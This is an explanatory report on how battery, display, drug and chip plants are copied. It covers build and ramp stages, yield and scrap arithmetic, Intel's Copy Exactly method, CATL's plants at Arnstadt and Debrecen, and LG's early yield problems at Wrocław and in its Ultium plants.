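# Copying factories: how battery, display and drug plants are replicated, compared with chip fabs

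## How a factory is copied and how the speed of copying is measured

Factory replication means building another production line or plant to the design of one that already works. Makers of lithium-ion batteries, flat-panel displays, medicines and computer chips all do it. Their processes are expensive to develop and take years to master, and a working plant is usually the most complete record of how to run them. Some copies reach their planned output soon after opening, while others throw away much of what they make for years.

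If AI and robots came to do most industrial work, automated factories could build more automated factories, and physical output might grow very fast, a prospect some writers call an industrial explosion. Its pace would depend partly on how long it takes to copy an advanced factory and get the copy running properly. Several industries have been copying factories this way for decades.

### From bare site to steady output

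Adding a plant involves five broad stages: site and permits, the building shell, ordering and installing tools (the industry's word for production machines), qualification, and ramp.

Much of the work of building a factory comes before construction. Fraunhofer FFB, a research institute, plans battery plants using the German engineering guideline VDI 5200, and its *Build and Ramp up* places five of the guideline's seven phases before construction. In these phases, planners set objectives, analyse the starting situation, draw up a concept, work out the detailed layout and prepare a cost plan. A company copying its own plant already has much of this on file, but it needs new permits because permits are issued for a specific site. In the United States, some permits must be obtained before construction starts. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* identifies the Clean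 Air Act and the hazardous waste rules as the programs that most slowed chip plants in the past.

The factory's shell is more or less ordinary construction, but fitting it with tools is more complex. Semiconductor Digest reports that a large chip plant, or fab, can hold 2,000 tools, with an average of 50 process and utility connections each. Battery plants need fewer machines. Fraunhofer's *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production*, a white paper written with RWTH Aachen University, puts the number at more than 100 for a plant making 13 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of cells a year. Installation can be quick. The schedule for one plant of the Chinese battery maker Gotion, given in SMM's *Gotion High-tech's Largest Western China ESS Battery Plant to Commence Operation*, allowed about three months from the first equipment deliveries in July to the end of commissioning (switching on and testing the machines)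 in October.

A new line must then pass qualification, the tests required before the company may sell its output. In chipmaking, these are tests of the product's performance and endurance (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996, *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing*). Battery makers run small pre-series batches, often on a pilot line elsewhere, and then a "zero series" on the real machines under production conditions. Approval after that series marks the start of production, or SOP.

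The ramp runs from the first saleable product to steady output at planned capacity. Definitions vary, so ramp times from different sources may not be comparable. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, for example, measures the ramp from the end of development.

Several of these stages can overlap. Companies order tools with long delivery times before the building has a roof, train operators during construction, and start the first line while contractors are still fitting out the next. McKinsey's *Power spike* recommends running as many construction steps in parallel as possible to shorten the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the opening date. Overlap gets expensive when the design is unfinished. McKinsey's *Gigafactory delivery on time* reports that battery makers often break ground while still developing both the cell and the process. This leaves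 the choice of equipment, the utilities and the schedule uncertain. A company copying a finished plant should avoid most of this uncertainty.

The last stages are much harder to overlap. Engineers cannot qualify a process until the machines are installed. They also cannot tune a line without data that only the running line produces, which Fraunhofer calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

A claim such as "built in nine months" may cover only the shell and the first tools, and it may leave out permits. Build times also depend on the type of plant. Gotion's plant in Thailand produced its first battery pack 11 months after construction started, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Gotion High-Tech opens EV battery plant in Thailand*. Volkswagen's Chinese venture says it built a battery-system plant in 12 months, according to the same publication. Both plants assemble packs, which is far simpler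 than making the cells. For cell plants, McKinsey gives 18 to 24 months from the start of construction to the start of production as the best in the industry, and says the average project slips by six to nine months.

A plant still has to ramp up after the start of production (SOP). Mysteel reports that the Xinyang plant of CALB, another Chinese cell maker, is scheduled to reach full production in January 2028, at least fifteen months after production begins. The choice of starting point can change a figure by just as much. Chip fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days (about 22 months) from the start of construction to production, according to VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), cited in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for American fabs, but includes permitting and design.

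Construction time may reveal little about whether a factory can deliver, as the Swedish battery start-up Northvolt shows. *How gigafactory construction is happening at lightning speed* (Voigt, 2021) praised battery factories that companies were building "in months", and opened with a picture of Northvolt's plant. Northvolt then failed to deliver cells in the quantity and time it had promised, and BMW cancelled an order worth about two billion euros, as Fraunhofer recounts.

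### Capacity, yield and doubling time

Nameplate capacity is the yearly output a plant is designed to produce, whether or not it achieves it. Most announcements use this number, which can greatly overstate actual output. Fraunhofer's map of European battery plants, as of May 2024, adds up to about 1,800 GWh a year, but this total includes both existing and announced plants and counts each at the largest size it could theoretically reach. The OECD's database of chip fabs lists each fab's status, from planned to full production, which helps separate existing capacity from planned capacity, though "planned" can include a fab whose construction is five or more years away.

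Three ratios connect nameplate capacity to what a company can sell:

- Utilization is actual output as a share of nameplate capacity.
- Yield is the share of units started that come out good.
- Scrap rate is the share of material or units thrown away as defective.

If a company counts both in units, and reworks nothing, yield and scrap rate add up to 100 percent. They come apart when it counts scrap by material, since a battery plant can discard a lot of coated foil before the foil ever becomes a cell. Take a 40 GWh plant that runs at 60 percent utilization, counting everything that comes off the line, and scraps 20 percent of it. The plant has 40 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 19.2 GWh to sell, less than half of its nameplate. (Some companies count only good cells as output. Their utilization figure already includes the yield, and multiplying by yield again would be a mistake.)

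Bad units cost as much to make as good ones, so a lower yield raises the cost of each good unit. If making each unit costs *w* and a fraction *y* of the units are good, each good unit costs *w*/*y*. In an example from Appleyard and colleagues, a 20 percent yield loss raises unit cost by 25 percent.

In Fraunhofer's model of a 40 GWh battery plant, each percentage point of scrap costs about 30,000 euros a day at full utilization, so a scrap rate of 30 percent costs about 900,000 euros a day. Each day's delay in starting production costs about 1.1 million euros in lost profit, so opening on time with 30 percent scrap is nearly as expensive as not opening. Scrap rates of 15 to 30 percent are common in a battery plant's first years, and about ten percent is typical even after five.

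For a whole company or industry, the usual measure of speed is the doubling time, the time in which capacity or output grows to twice its size. At a steady yearly growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, it is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Capacity that grows by 40 percent a year therefore doubles in 0.693 / 0.336, or about 2.1 years. The formula applies to both nameplate capacity and output, but the two can give quite different doubling times while many new plants are still ramping up.

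Doubling time is also a poor measure of how long a single copy takes. If a company with one plant opens three more of the same size after two years, its capacity has quadrupled, so its doubling time is one year even though each new plant took two years to build. A company can grow fast by copying quickly or by starting many slow copies at once, and the second mostly requires money, suppliers and people.

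### Copy Exactly

Copy Exactly, a method from the chip industry, is the strictest well-documented way to copy a plant. Intel introduced it around 1991, according to *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004). It is a useful yardstick for battery, display and drug plants.

Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later chaired the company, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that half a dozen Intel plants nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment, processes and recipes. This made it almost impossible to move a product from one plant to another. He recalled telling 21 senior manufacturing managers that this would end, and that he would overrule them if they voted against it.

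Small differences matter in a fab because hundreds of operations interact. Once the features on a chip shrank below a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), conditions that engineers had been able to ignore, such as barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water, began to affect the result. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. If a new fab differs from the old one in dozens of such ways, engineers have dozens of possible causes to consider whenever a wafer comes out wrong, and the time they need to find the cause rises steeply with the number of possibilities.

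Intel's rule was to copy "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run", in the words of the Intel engineer C. J. McDonald, quoted in WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)*. Exceptions were allowed only when copying was physically impossible, as with mains voltage in Europe, or when a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. An engineer who wanted a different pump with fewer bends in the vacuum line, arguing that the pressure would be the same, was refused because the pressure might match under ideal conditions but behave differently during transients or as the equipment aged.

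The new line then has to match the old one at four levels, in this order:

1. Physical inputs: gas flows, temperatures, pressures and power at each machine, along with the piping, circuit boards and software behind them.
2. Step outputs: what each process step leaves on the wafer, such as the thickness or resistance of a film.
3. Module tests: measurements on special test structures that several steps build up together.
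4. The product: the characteristics of the finished chip.

Engineers apply a formal statistical test at each level before moving to the next. If a test fails, they look for the cause, going back to the level below if necessary. They must not compensate for the fault by adjusting something else. For example, if a film comes out slightly thin, running the machine a little longer would fix the thickness, but it would leave the original fault in place and might shift some other property that nobody measures.

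Both plants keep changing after the first copy, so Intel put changes under joint control before the transfer began. Each approved change went into the development line and the production lines within a week, or on an agreed schedule. An engineer at a production site could still propose an improvement, but all sites had to adopt it together. Teams from both sides audited both lines for unintended differences. According to WikiChip, suppliers also can't modify a part once Intel has approved it.

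New factories reportedly matched the development line's yields sooner under Copy Exactly. At the 0.8-micron generation, under the older and looser approach, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to reach equal yields. At 0.5 microns, with Copy Exactly, two new factories started up with the same yields as the development line. By 1998, with the 0.25-micron process in production, Intel described equal yields from the first test wafers as routine. Faults still occurred, but engineers found them sooner. When fine metal lines on the chips turned out defective, engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they used a simple experiment to trace the defect to a typing error in a recipe.

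All of this is Intel's own account of its method. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) reports the same pattern across three generations, but Gasser also worked at Intel, and the Intel Foundation funded part of Terwiesch and Xu's research. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of copying. In the Stanford eCorner talk, Barrett credits the company's recovery to statistical process control and better engineering discipline, which Intel taught to its whole workforce in the late 1980s, and these probably account for some of the improvement in yields.

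Independent research supports at least part of the method. Using a University of California, Berkeley, study of fabs at many companies, Appleyard and colleagues report that performance was better when the development and production fabs had identical equipment, and also when they shared a site. Fabs that opened with many defects had great difficulty catching up, so the first month matters a lot. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests that identical conditions would help because part of what engineers learn is specific to the place where they develop the process, and is lost in a transfer. None of this research tests Intel's full set of rules, and the Berkeley data left large differences between companies unexplained.

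Terwiesch and Xu turned the trade-off into a mathematical model. A plant's knowledge of its process rises with the effort it puts into learning and falls with every change to the recipe, roughly

change in knowledge = *a* × learning effort − *b* × process change

where *a* stands for how easy the process is to learn and *b* for how badly a change disrupts it. Yield rises with knowledge, by less and less as it nears 100 percent. Changing the recipe lowers unit cost in the long run but makes some of the existing knowledge obsolete. The best policy can then be to freeze the recipe for a time, even if changes are free. Freezing pays when a company understands the process poorly at the start, when learning is difficult, when the product will sell for only a short time and when demand is climbing steeply.

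Where those conditions don't hold, exact copying may not be worthwhile. Intel had to equip new fabs with the same machine models as its development fab, and a marketing director at an equipment vendor told an interviewer that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". By 2004 almost every chipmaker knew of the method, but most of Intel's competitors had declined to adopt it.

### Three degrees of copying

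Few companies copy this strictly, so later comparisons use a coarser scale. An **exact copy** has the same machines, recipes and settings as the original, and one authority approves changes for all sites. A **standard design with local changes** keeps the process and general layout but adapts to local building codes, suppliers and power supplies, or uses newer machines. In a **redesign at each site**, the company uses its existing product and experience but chooses the equipment and recipes again, much as Intel's plant managers did before Barrett outvoted them.

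Real plants do not always fit these categories neatly. Appleyard and colleagues point out that a development fab for memory chips cannot reproduce the volumes of a production fab, even with identical machines. It is also not obvious how exact a copy should be. Barrett boasted that Intel's factories had the same paint and tiles, but Intel's engineers had warned against spending money to match things that have no effect on the process.

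A factory with nearly identical equipment can still ramp up slowly. Some Asian battery makers intend to reproduce their home factories "almost one-to-one" in Europe, but Fraunhofer says that they also face the long delays and high scrap rates of European start-ups. Their machines have to be shipped from Asia and meet different safety and fire codes, and the suppliers' specialists are far away. McKinsey lists these problems for any battery plant far from its equipment makers. Many of the people running the line are also new to the work.

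## CATL's standardized cell plants in China, Germany and Hungary

Contemporary Amperex Technology (CATL), the world's largest battery maker, has built plants in China and Europe, so its record helps to show how much of the difficulty of copying a plant comes from the new location. In its 2025 Hong Kong listing document, CATL counted 13 manufacturing bases at the end of 2024: eleven in China, one at Arnstadt in Thuringia, Germany, and one at Debrecen in eastern Hungary. The count includes Debrecen even though the site did not yet make cells and only joined finished ones into modules.

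### How a lithium-ion cell is made

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, a cathode and an anode, through a liquid electrolyte. Each electrode is a thin layer of powder on metal foil. CATL's process runs roughly as follows:

1. Mixing and coating: machines mix the powders into slurries, then spread the cathode slurry on aluminium foil and the anode slurry on copper foil. Ovens dry the coating.
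2. Pressing and cutting: rollers compress the dried layer, and cutters slit the foil into strips and shape the tabs that will carry the current.
3. Assembly: a winding machine rolls up the two electrodes with a separator, a thin film that keeps them from touching. After hot pressing, an insulation test and an X-ray, the roll goes into a metal can and a welder closes the top.
4. Drying and filling: after a leak test, the cell bakes in a vacuum to drive out moisture. A machine injects the electrolyte, and the cell stands while the liquid soaks in.
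5. Formation: the cell gets its first charge, which grows a protective film on the anode and releases gas. Machines remove the gas, top up the electrolyte and weld the filling hole shut.
6. Ageing and grading: the cell stands again. The plant then measures its voltage, resistance and self-discharge (the charge it loses while idle) and sorts it by capacity.

The tests before filling can find a short circuit or a crooked roll. They can't measure how much charge the cell will hold or how quickly it will lose that charge, because a cell doesn't work as a battery without electrolyte. If the coating on one electrode is slightly too thin or contains a speck of metal, the cell may pass every check until formation. Some defects show up only during ageing, as a slow loss of voltage.

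If a coating fault took two weeks to show, a plant making 40 GWh a year would produce about 1.5 GWh of suspect cells in the meantime, enough for some 25,000 cars with 60 kWh batteries. Engineers tuning a new line would also wait two weeks to see the effect of changing a setting on the coating machine, so they would get at most 26 rounds of trial and correction a year unless they ran several trials side by side.

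CATL tries to catch faults earlier, and says it has more than 7,000 quality control points at critical stages of production. It also says it has cut its cell failure rate from parts per million to parts per billion. This rate appears to apply to finished cells, so a plant could achieve it and still scrap many defective cells before shipping.

### What CATL standardizes

CATL says it uses the same proprietary production system (PSL) in its manufacturing bases, and credits it with a faster pace and better yield. Software covers every stage from process development to mass production. CATL found construction abroad slow and expensive, so for plants there it developed "small, standardized and modular facilities" and lines that staff can reconfigure for a different product. It also increased automation to raise output per worker.

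"Small" presumably refers to the building blocks, since CATL plans 100 GWh a year at Debrecen, starting with a first phase of 40 GWh.

CATL's cells come in several chemistries, mainly lithium iron phosphate (LFP) and nickel-based "ternary" cathodes, and its storage batteries alone use cells of at least four sizes, from 280 to 587 ampere-hours. The base at Xining in western China makes only storage batteries, while Ningde makes both storage and vehicle batteries on a site about fifteen times as large. Even on the same line, a new product can need different slurries, cans and machine settings, so CATL wants lines that are easy to reconfigure.

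Utilities differ too. Debrecen Sun's *CATL to launch battery cell production in Debrecen* reports that CATL changed the cooling technology at the Debrecen plant. It also reports that the amended environmental permit sets energy use nearly 30 percent below the earlier plan and drinking-water demand at about a third of the earlier figure.

CATL also says it keeps refining its overseas designs and applies the improvements to the next plant. Under Copy Exactly, Intel would have made each change at all its sites at once. On the scale from the previous section, CATL's European plants are a standard design with local changes. It is harder to judge from a document written for investors how closely their machines and recipes match those in China.

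### Growth at home

CATL's company-wide figures mostly reflect its plants in China, where it made the vast majority of its batteries between 2022 and 2024. The 2025 capacity and utilization figures come from the annual report, as summarized in CarNewsChina's *CATL reports record breaking financial results in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Capacity (GWh) | Output (GWh) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 390 | 325 | 83.4% |
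| 2023 | 552 | 389 | 70.5% |
| 2024 | 676 | 516 | 76.3% |
| 2025 | 772 | about 748 | 96.9% |

The output figure for 2025 is capacity multiplied by utilization. Sales were lower, at 661 GWh, according to CATL's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026).

Between 2022 and 2025, CATL's capacity was doubling about every three years and its output about every two and a half. The difference arose in 2025. If utilization had stayed at its 2024 level, the new capacity would have added about 73 GWh of output that year. The other 159 GWh or so came from running plants closer to their limit. CATL can't repeat that gain at 97 percent utilization, but it had another 321 GWh of capacity under construction.

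From 2022 to 2024, CATL added 286 GWh of capacity by building at many sites at once. That is equivalent to seven plants the size of Debrecen's first phase.

Dates for individual Chinese bases are incomplete. CATL set up the project company for Fuding, one of the largest, in January 2021, and a later 40 GWh expansion raises the planned capacity there to 149 GWh, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *CATL plans to expand sodium-ion battery production capacity by 40 GWh*. This isn't enough to determine when a line there started or how long it took to ramp up.

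### Arnstadt

CATL registered its German company in September 2018 and says construction began that year, though it may be counting some of the planning as construction. CATL says the plant began operating in 2022, while TechNode's *China’s CATL files for secondary listing in Hong Kong to fund expansion* (2025) gives early 2023 and a capacity of 14 GWh a year. By either date, CATL took about four years to open a plant with roughly two percent of the company's 2024 capacity.

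The plant also had to satisfy its customers. CATL says Arnstadt was the first battery plant in Europe to receive Volkswagen's certification for cells.

Production at Arnstadt has ramped up slowly. At the end of 2024, CATL described its overseas capacity as still ramping up. In October 2025, nearly three years after production began, the German government's investment agency, GTAI, reported in *Battery Producer to Expand Eastern German Test Capacity* (2025) that CATL was "gradually ramping up production there". The plant made its first full-year profit in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *CATL’s Hungary Plant Starts Trial Production of Battery Cells* (2026). Without yearly output and scrap figures for the plant, it is impossible to tell how much of the slow ramp was due to process difficulties and how much to weak orders.

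### Debrecen

The Hungarian plant has a much fuller record:

- August 2022: CATL (2022) announced a 100 GWh plant on 221 hectares, at a cost of 7.34 billion euros. It intended to start construction that year.
- February 2023: the county government office issued the environmental permit, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian Government Office preparing to take drastic action in CATL case* (2025).
- Summer 2023: construction of the first cell building began. At the time CATL planned trial operation for 2024 and production for 2025, as S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *CATL to start construction of a new battery factory in Hungary* reported.
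- Autumn 2024: CATL began assembling modules on two lines in a leased hall.
- July 2025: CATL had by now suspended the second of the site's three phases indefinitely.
- December 2025: CATL said it had finished the cell factory and installed the machines. Its European head expected series production in March or April 2026 if the permits arrived, according to Daily News Hungary's *Chinese battery maker giant CATL revealed when serial production will start*.
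- May 2026: a new module line with a capacity of 5 GWh a year started up, as described in Battery-Tech Network's *CATL Launches 5 GWh Battery Module Assembly in Debrecen*. The cell factory was still waiting for approval to begin trial production.
- August 2026: the authorities granted an occupancy permit for the first part of the cell building, but halted work in three production areas over workers' exposure to nickel.
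- 22 September 2026: trial cell production began on two lines.

CATL's Debrecen plant began trial production more than 20 months later than first planned and four years after CATL announced it. Evertiq's *CATL starts trial cell production in Debrecen* (2026) reported on 1 October that CATL had still not said when series production would start.

### What held Debrecen up

Permits account for most of the delay in 2026. CATL had largely completed the factory but could not start test production without regulatory approval, according to EVMagz's *CATL’s Debrecen battery plant faces delays as cell production awaits regulatory approval*. Local residents had already challenged the environmental permit in court, and in March 2025 two court-appointed experts found that it dealt inadequately with water use, noise and wildlife. The county office called their conclusions subjective and asked the court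 to disregard them. Late water and sewage works could also delay the handover by up to a year, according to reports in May 2025.

CATL's own mistakes caused some of its trouble with the authorities. In spring 2026 green liquid escaped from a sewer line at the site. CATL said it was a dye for leak tests, but the water authority withdrew a permit for treating industrial wastewater, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary* (2026). Battery-News' *CATL Debrecen* reports that in August the authorities refused an occupancy permit for the second part of the cell building because the site plan did not match what CATL had built.

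The nickel case is closer to a process problem. CATL found raised nickel levels in nine employees. Inspectors then found inadequate protective equipment and stopped work in the areas where machines laser-cut the electrode foils, wind them and dry the cells. According to Battery-Tech Network's *CATL Hungary Cell Plant Suspended Over Safety Issues*, the exposure happened during debugging and trial runs. Regulators still let CATL test equipment, as Caixin's *CATL’s Hungary Cell Plant Halted After Nickel Exposure Incident* (2026) reported, and trial production began four weeks after the halt. The episode probably delayed the plant by weeks, while CATL spent months waiting for permits.

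Politics was also a factor. Hungary's opposition won the April 2026 election, and the new government began reviewing large investments its predecessor had approved. Two other Chinese companies in the battery business, Semcorp and BYD, also faced regulatory action and delays.

Customers had booked all 40 GWh of the first phase by December 2025, so weak demand doesn't explain its late start. When the cells didn't arrive, CATL supplied Mercedes-Benz from China and paid the extra logistics costs itself, which gave it good reason to open the plant sooner. Demand does matter for the later phases. CATL blamed uncertainty over American tariffs when it suspended the second one, and Hungary's new government has since said it will not back further phases, according to Daily News Hungary.

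There is little sign that hiring was the bottleneck. CATL had been recruiting since 2023, and by December 2025 it employed more than 1,000 people and aimed for 1,500 in the first quarter of 2026. Module assembly also sped up without apparent difficulty, from about 24,000 modules a month over the winter to about 66,000 a month over the summer. Cumulative output was just over 120,000 modules in December 2025, 240,000 in early May 2026 and 537,000 in late September. However, these modules used cells from CATL's other plants, and joining finished cells is much easier than making them.

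It is too early to judge the cell lines' yield, because the scrap and retuning that slow a battery plant's first years begin only when it starts making cells in large numbers.

### How much slower is CATL abroad?

The Debrecen plant took 37 to 39 months from the start of construction to trial production. That is at least 13 months longer than McKinsey's best-practice range of 18 to 24 months, which runs to the start of saleable production, a stage Debrecen had not yet reached.

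The wait for permits accounts for only part of the difference. In December 2025 CATL said the machines were in place, but in September 2026 it said it had finished fitting out the building that spring. CATL therefore waited between four and nine months for permits after finishing the plant. Even on the earlier date, construction and installation had taken about two and a half years. Late water and sewage works may explain some of this, and so may slow spending, since CATL had spent only 700 million euros by February 2025, two and a half years after announcing the project. CATL might have built slowly on purpose if it was unsure of European demand.

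CATL probably takes at least a year longer to open a cell plant in Europe than the industry benchmark for a well-run project. The available dates for its Chinese plants are too sparse to compare with Debrecen's. Debrecen was somewhat faster than Arnstadt, taking about three years to reach trial production, while Arnstadt took about four to start operations. Debrecen's first phase is also nearly three times as large. CATL says it learned in Germany how to shorten construction, and the improvement is consistent with that, although two plants are limited evidence.

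A standard design can save engineering work and shorten construction, but it doesn't prevent delays caused by lawsuits or the lack of a sewer connection. At Debrecen, CATL kept missing its target dates even as the plant got closer to opening. In September 2025, its European head was still aiming to start production at the end of that year or the beginning of the next, according to EVMagz.

### Joint ventures and licensing

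One of CATL's two other ways to expand abroad is to share a plant with a customer. In late November 2025 it announced the start of construction on an LFP cell and module plant in Zaragoza, Spain, a joint venture with the carmaker Stellantis. The plant will mainly supply Stellantis. A joint venture spreads the investment and comes with a buyer for much of the output, which reduces the risk that slowed the later phases at Debrecen. CATL still has to install and tune the lines in a new place with new workers.

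CATL also licenses its technology to companies that build their own plants, an arrangement it calls the LRS model, for licence, royalty and service. In the best-known example, Ford owns a battery plant in Michigan and uses CATL's technology to make LFP cells there. The service matters because a licence gives a company the right to use a process but not the experience of running it. Licensing is therefore a form of technology transfer, which means moving a production process and the knowledge needed to run it to another site. It is harder than copying a plant within one company because much of the know-how belongs to engineers who work for someone else.

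Licensing lets CATL grow without financing each plant or obtaining its permits. It also gives CATL a way into the United States, where its position is politically difficult because the Pentagon has alleged that it has links to the Chinese military, which CATL denies. But a licensed plant still depends on supplies from abroad. A commentator quoted in Climate Energy Finance's *Why China’s cash rich battery king needs a blockbuster share sale* (2025) pointed out that the materials for these batteries all come from China, so tariffs can raise the cost of cells even when an American company makes them in the United States.

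## Korean battery makers' yield and scrap problems in Europe and the United States

CATL has only just begun making cells at Debrecen, but South Korean companies have run cell plants abroad for years, and some of their yields are public. LG makes cells near Wrocław in Poland and, with General Motors (GM), in Ohio and Tennessee. SK On has plants in Hungary and the US state of Georgia. Several of these plants have at times produced far less than their nameplate capacity, in some cases because too many cells were defective and in others because demand was too low. A low utilization figure alone doesn't show which problem a plant had.

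### Wrocław's first years

LG Chem, whose battery business is now LG Energy Solution, completed its Polish plant in 2018. It set up and tested the first production lines in South Korea before shipping them there, according to Porsche's *Charging Up the Car Industry*. Even so, the plant's yield was only in the 70 percent range in October 2019. By some point in 2020 it was close to 90 percent, people with direct knowledge of the plant told TheElec, a Korean electronics news site. LG had sent a task force to reorganize operations and installed automatic equipment to replace operators, who had been hard to hire and train. One line that made cells only for Volkswagen was already above 90 percent.

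A modest fault rate at each stage can produce a yield of 70 to 80 percent. LG's cells go through fifteen production stages, with more than 1,500 process parameters in total. If each stage passes 98 percent of what reaches it, about 74 percent of the cells pass all fifteen (0.98^15). To reach 90 percent, the average stage has to pass 99.3 percent, so LG had to remove roughly two thirds of the losses. In practice the losses are uneven, and Fraunhofer considers mixing, coating, and cutting and folding the electrodes the riskiest steps.

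LG's customers ran short of cells during this period. Audi had already cut its production plans for the e-tron, an electric SUV, in April 2019, The Driven (2020) reported. In February 2020 Jaguar confirmed that it had cut production of its I-Pace because of a supply bottleneck. Audi stopped making the e-tron on 20 February. Autovista24's *Battery shortage halts Audi e-tron production* (2020) reported that a restart was expected five days later, while AutoTechInsight's *Audi halts e-tron production over battery supply shortage* reported a stoppage until 3 March. CleanTechnica's *Lack Of Batteries Forces Audi To Curtail Production Of e-tron Electric SUV* (2020) cited a report in the German magazine Manager Magazin that Mercedes-Benz had halved its 2020 target for the electric EQC to 30,000 cars, which Mercedes denied. According to The Drive, the magazine blamed quality control at Wrocław for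 all three carmakers' cutbacks.

Weak demand was clearly not the problem at that time. Raising the yield from 75 to 90 percent produces a fifth more good cells from the same machines, so low yield probably caused much of the shortage. It may not have caused all of it, because LG was still expanding the plant, and delays in starting new lines can also leave customers short.

### Scrap rates in the first five years

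Wrocław's early yield was fairly normal for a new battery plant. Fraunhofer and RWTH Aachen averaged published scrap rates by plant age. The average is 96 percent at the very start of production, then falls quickly for two years and more slowly after that. The last two columns of this table apply these averages to a plant that starts 40 GWh of cells a year.

| Years since start of production | Average scrap rate | Good cells (GWh a year) | Cost of scrap (million euros a year) |
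|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 28.5 | 288 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 32.8 | 181 |
| 3 | 14.9% | 34.0 | 149 |
| 4 | 10.2% | 35.9 | 102 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 36.6 | 86 |

Fraunhofer's rounded scrap rates are 15 to 30 percent in the first years and about ten percent after five years. At those rates, the plant would make 28 to 34 GWh of good cells in an early year and 36 GWh in year five.

The averages draw on only six sources, one of them confidential. The others include Morrow, a Norwegian battery start-up, the consultancy Roland Berger, and VisiConsult, which sells X-ray inspection equipment. The researchers compiled these figures and did not measure scrap in factories. The sources may also count scrap differently, some by cell and some by weight of material. A second set of five publications gives scrap rates of 4 to 30 percent without the age of the plant. Fraunhofer and RWTH Aachen sell help with ramp-ups,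 so they have some interest in the problem looking large. The general pattern is believable, but the data are too weak to support averages given to decimal places.

The cost column uses Fraunhofer's estimate of about ten million euros a year for each percentage point of scrap, which assumes the plant can sell its scrap for 70 percent of the price of a cell. If the scrap were worthless, the loss would be more than three times as large, or nearly a billion euros in the first year.

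The table also assumes that the plant runs at full speed from the start, which no new plant does. The coating machine determines the speed of a battery line. Engineers start it slowly to control the process and waste less material, then work up to 60 to 80 metres of foil a minute. If the plant starts only 20 GWh of cells in its first year and scraps 28.8 percent of them, it has about 14 GWh to sell. By year five, at full speed and with 8.6 percent scrap, it has nearly 37 GWh. Lower scrap alone would raise saleable output by 28 percent, and higher speed alone would double it.

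A young plant can lose more output to slow running than to scrap, although high scrap is one reason for running slowly. Slow running also makes utilization hard to interpret, because a plant running at half capacity may have plenty of orders but engineers who aren't yet confident enough to speed up the coater.

Fraunhofer warns that Asian makers run into the same trouble when they copy their home plants "almost one-to-one", but it doesn't name companies or give separate scrap figures. LG's Wrocław plant is a good example, because LG had tested the lines at home and still scrapped more than a fifth of the plant's cells the year after it was completed.

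### Were the workers to blame?

LG was still having difficulties in Poland in 2023, when its chief technology officer, Youngjoon Shin, told a conference in Seoul that the company had struggled to raise both the speed and the quality of production there. Bloomberg's *European Workers Not as Diligent as Koreans, LG Energy Says* (2023) reported that he partly blamed the workers. He said Polish workers had less sense of ownership than Koreans and were bad at handling anything LG hadn't given them instructions for. He also admitted that LG had not understood Polish culture at first.

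There is little evidence that workers' attitude was the main cause. Wrocław's yield was close to the average for battery plants of its age, so there was no unusual failure to blame on the workers. Yield also rose by about 15 percentage points within months, while the plant still depended on local staff. The new machines replaced some operators, so human error probably played a part. But TheElec's sources described a problem with hiring and training rather than a lack of diligence.

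Maintenance, which is mostly management's job to organize, was another weakness. LG hired Porsche's consulting arm, which concluded that better maintenance would let the plant meet demand without extra resources. The plant's president put the gain in output at 14 percent, but Porsche published that figure in its own consulting magazine, so it is partly an advertisement.

A fair test would compare Wrocław with a Korean line of the same age making the same cell. Bloomberg's report includes no such figures from Shin.

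His remark about instructions is more useful than the one about ownership. If workers in Korea routinely fix faults that the instructions don't cover, part of the process is known only to them, and LG could not ship it to Poland with the machines. Intel's engineers would have recognized this problem. Fraunhofer reports that even established battery makers struggle to pass knowledge from existing plants to new ones, and that language barriers make this harder because most specialists come from Japan, China and Korea.

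The pandemic made this harder for the lines that LG was adding in 2020. Korean experts could not easily travel, so those already in Poland extended their stay and others helped remotely. The travel problems can't explain the yield in October 2019, before the pandemic began.

Expansion may explain why LG's Wrocław plant, which was close to 90 percent yield in 2020, was still in difficulty three years later. LG expected the plant to have 40 GWh of capacity in 2020. By 2023 it had 70 GWh, and LG was aiming for 100 GWh by 2025. Each new line starts with high scrap, which lowers the site's average yield even if the older lines keep improving.

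### Ultium's second plant

LG's American plants ramped up more smoothly than its plant in Poland, though their workers were also new to making batteries. Ultium Cells, a joint venture of LG and GM, started production at Warren, Ohio, in August 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ultium Cells Plant 1 Begins Production in August 2022*. Its second plant, at Spring Hill, Tennessee, followed in March 2024. In KED Global's *Ultium Cells Spring Hill* (2024), the plant's head, Kim Young-duck, says it achieved a yield of over 90 percent after one month. The Polish plant took more than a year to reach that yield.

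Kim gave this figure while showing journalists around his own factory, and it probably covers only a small part of the plant. Ultium had told InsideEVs it would start with a single cell line in February 2024. A 90 percent yield is much easier to maintain on one line with a team of specialists than across a whole plant. Still, the average new plant in Fraunhofer's data scraps 29 percent after a year, so 90 percent in the first month would be very good even on one line.

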